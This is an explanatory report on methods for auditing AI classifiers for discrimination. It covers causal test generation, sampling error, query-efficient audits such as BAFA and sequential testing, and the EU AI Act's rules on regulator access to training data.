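Each of the 1,296 experimental cases combines a dataset, a protected attribute, a type of model, a search tool and a fairness measure, so the cases are not 1,296 separate systems. CausalFT improved the search in 93% of them and found up to 420 more discriminatory records. Du and Chen also compared it with a method that picks the related input by correlation alone. CausalFT was better in 64% of cases and about equal in 34%, so in about a third of cases the causal graph added little beyond what correlation provided.

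These figures measure how well the search tool finds failures. Suppose that 1% of a lender's applicants would get a different answer if their recorded sex changed. For the same classifier and applicants, one tool might generate 10,000 records and find 2,000 failures, while a better tool might find 4,000. To turn either count into a rate, the auditor would need to know how often each generated record occurs among real applicants. With a representative sample, the auditor could run the flip test on every record and estimate the 1% directly.

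### Comparing groups without a causal graph

An agency can check demographic parity without the graph, but the rates it compares still depend on who is in the file. Garcia Bourrée, Lautraite and colleagues (2025) prove in *P2NIA* that the error can be as large as the distance between the auditor's records and the real applicants. They define this distance as the largest difference in how common any type of record is in the two populations.

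The model constructed in the proof can be illustrated with a lender that approves half of men and half of women, except that among applicants who tick a certain box, it approves all men and no women. If none of the lender's applicants tick the box but 15% of the people in the auditor's file do, the auditor measures a gap of 15 points when the true gap is zero.

The error was also large in a realistic test. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues trained a model on Californian census records to predict whether people earn more than $50,000, then audited it for sex discrimination with records from other states. The true gap was 1 point, but the estimates were off by about 13 points on average. An auditor using records from Nebraska, Idaho, Utah, Wyoming or the Dakotas would have reached the wrong verdict even with a tolerance of 20 points.

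The agency's causal graph solves part of this problem. If the auditor compares only people with the same education and age, having too many graduates in the file does not matter, but having too many people from South still does.

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues propose that the company supply the missing sample. The auditor names the protected attribute and the number of records it wants. The company runs its model on its own data, then either adds random noise to the records or generates artificial ones with similar statistics, and sends the result to the auditor. The auditor never queries the model. In their experiments, this method was more accurate than drawing every field at random, but random drawing is so crude that few agencies would choose it.

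The main experiments also gave people little privacy. The parameter ε controls how much noise the company adds, and these experiments used a value of 10. By the paper's formula, a yes-or-no field then keeps its true value 99.995% of the time, so the auditor receives almost the original data. With ε at 1, the field keeps its true value 73% of the time, and the estimates become less accurate.

The scheme also depends on the company's honesty. An agency with query access could run the supplied profiles through the classifier to get its actual outputs, but it would still have to trust that the profiles resemble real applicants.

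### Fewer queries from the same pool of records

Two methods from 2026 reduce the number of queries an audit needs. In *Audit Me If You Can*, Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026) estimate how much a language model's accuracy differs between two groups. They measure accuracy as the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen positive case, such as a hateful comment, above a negative one, such as a harmless comment.

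The BAFA method trains two small language models to imitate the classifier's answers so far. One makes the difference between the groups as large as those answers allow, and the other makes it as small as possible. BAFA then queries the texts on which the two models disagree most, and repeats the process until the range between the two differences is narrow enough. The table compares BAFA with stratified sampling, which draws texts at random from each group.

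| Model under audit | Average error allowed | Queries with BAFA | Queries with stratified sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech detector | 0.02 | 144 | 5,956 |
| Hate speech detector | 0.05 | 80 | 452 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, judging occupations from biographies | 0.02 | 340 | 1,748 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, judging occupations from biographies | 0.05 | 148 | 212 |

After 250 queries, BAFA's average error was 0.020 on the hate speech detector and 0.022 on GPT-4.1-mini, compared with 0.064 and 0.043 for stratified sampling. The most impressive reduction in queries came from a detector that the researchers had deliberately biased, whose true difference was about 0.14. For GPT-4.1-mini, the true difference was between 0.02 and 0.045, so an auditor who reported zero without making any queries would have been within 0.05. Even an error of 0.02 is large for a difference that small.

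*Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) describes an audit that saves queries by stopping early. The auditor sends records in random order and, after each answer, compares how well the results so far fit a gap above the legal tolerance and a gap within it. The audit stops when one fits sufficiently better, or ends as inconclusive if it first reaches 4,000 queries or runs out of records.

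The tested models predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. The audits used sex as the protected attribute and a tolerance of 5 points. Some checked demographic parity, and others checked equal opportunity, which compares the rates of favourable predictions only among people who actually earn more than $50,000. The table gives averages over 20 runs for one type of neural network.

| Data and measure | True gap | Queries with labels only | Queries with raw scores | Labels only: correct verdicts | Labels only: inconclusive |
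|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, demographic parity | 17.2 points | 191 | 77 | 100% | 0% |
| California, demographic parity | 9.2 points | 2,349 | 708 | 75% | 25% |
| Adult, equal opportunity | 7.5 points | 2,751 | 2,512 | 20% | 80% |
| California, equal opportunity | 2.0 points | 2,711 | 3,329 | 70% | 30% |

Stopping early worked well when the gap was far above the tolerance. When it was closer, many audits ended without a verdict, although none in the table reached a wrong one. Using raw scores, the numbers a model computes before converting them to probabilities, cut the number of queries needed for demographic parity by about 60% in the Adult data and 70% in the California data. But an audit of raw scores compares the groups' average scores rather than their rates of favourable decisions.

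When the audit used every available query, it gave the right verdict in all 20 runs, except for equal opportunity in the California data, where it was right in 19. A perfect result was guaranteed for equal opportunity in the Adult data because the audit used all 3,362 relevant records, the same ones from which Pitsiorlas and colleagues had calculated the true gap.

Both methods still need a sample. Hartmann and colleagues start with about 50,000 texts for which they already know the group and the right answer, and Pitsiorlas and colleagues treat their pool of records as the whole population. If the records came from a file of complaints, both methods would use fewer queries but still produce the wrong figure, because complaints don't represent the population.

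### Who can obtain training data in the European Union

Some authorities will be able to demand the data that Xu and colleagues' agency lacks. *Article 74* of the EU's AI Act gives market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that check whether AI systems comply, "full access" to the training, validation and testing data of high-risk systems. This applies where relevant and only to the extent their tasks require. They can get source code only if they need it to assess compliance and other checks have failed or proved insufficient. For banks, the authority is normally the national financial supervisor.

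Most of the Act has applied since 2 August 2026, but the rules for high-risk systems start later. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, they apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, which include hiring and credit scoring. For AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028. An authority that wants a hiring program's training data under this article will probably have to wait until December 2027. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, states that late technical standards and slow preparations by national governments made compliance harder than expected.

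Equality bodies, which are more likely to receive complaints of discrimination, have weaker powers. The original 2024 wording of *Article 77, EU AI Act* lets public bodies that protect fundamental rights see a system's documentation and, if that is not enough, ask the market surveillance authority to organise tests. The EU has since amended the article, and its title in *Chapter IX* now also mentions "cooperation with market surveillance authorities". According to Digital Austria's *Artificial Intelligence*, a body qualifies only if national law already gives it supervisory or enforcement powers over fundamental rights. In its *Letter to Department of Enterprise Tourism and Employment on EU Interpretative Note*, the Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission (IHREC) asked for changes so that equality bodies could "obtain, understand and use" the documentation effectively.

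Article 74 gives no access to training data to journalists, university researchers, campaign groups, complainants or agencies outside the EU. It also doesn't cover training data for systems that are not high-risk. The agency in Xu and colleagues' example could therefore be a European equality body, but after 2027 it probably could not be a market surveillance authority.

Even an authority with full access may find that the training data do not record race. The European Union's amended Act makes it easier for companies to fill this gap. Previously, only providers of high-risk systems were allowed to process sensitive personal data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The amendment extends this permission to organisations that use those systems and to providers and users of other AI systems, but it does not mention outside auditors.
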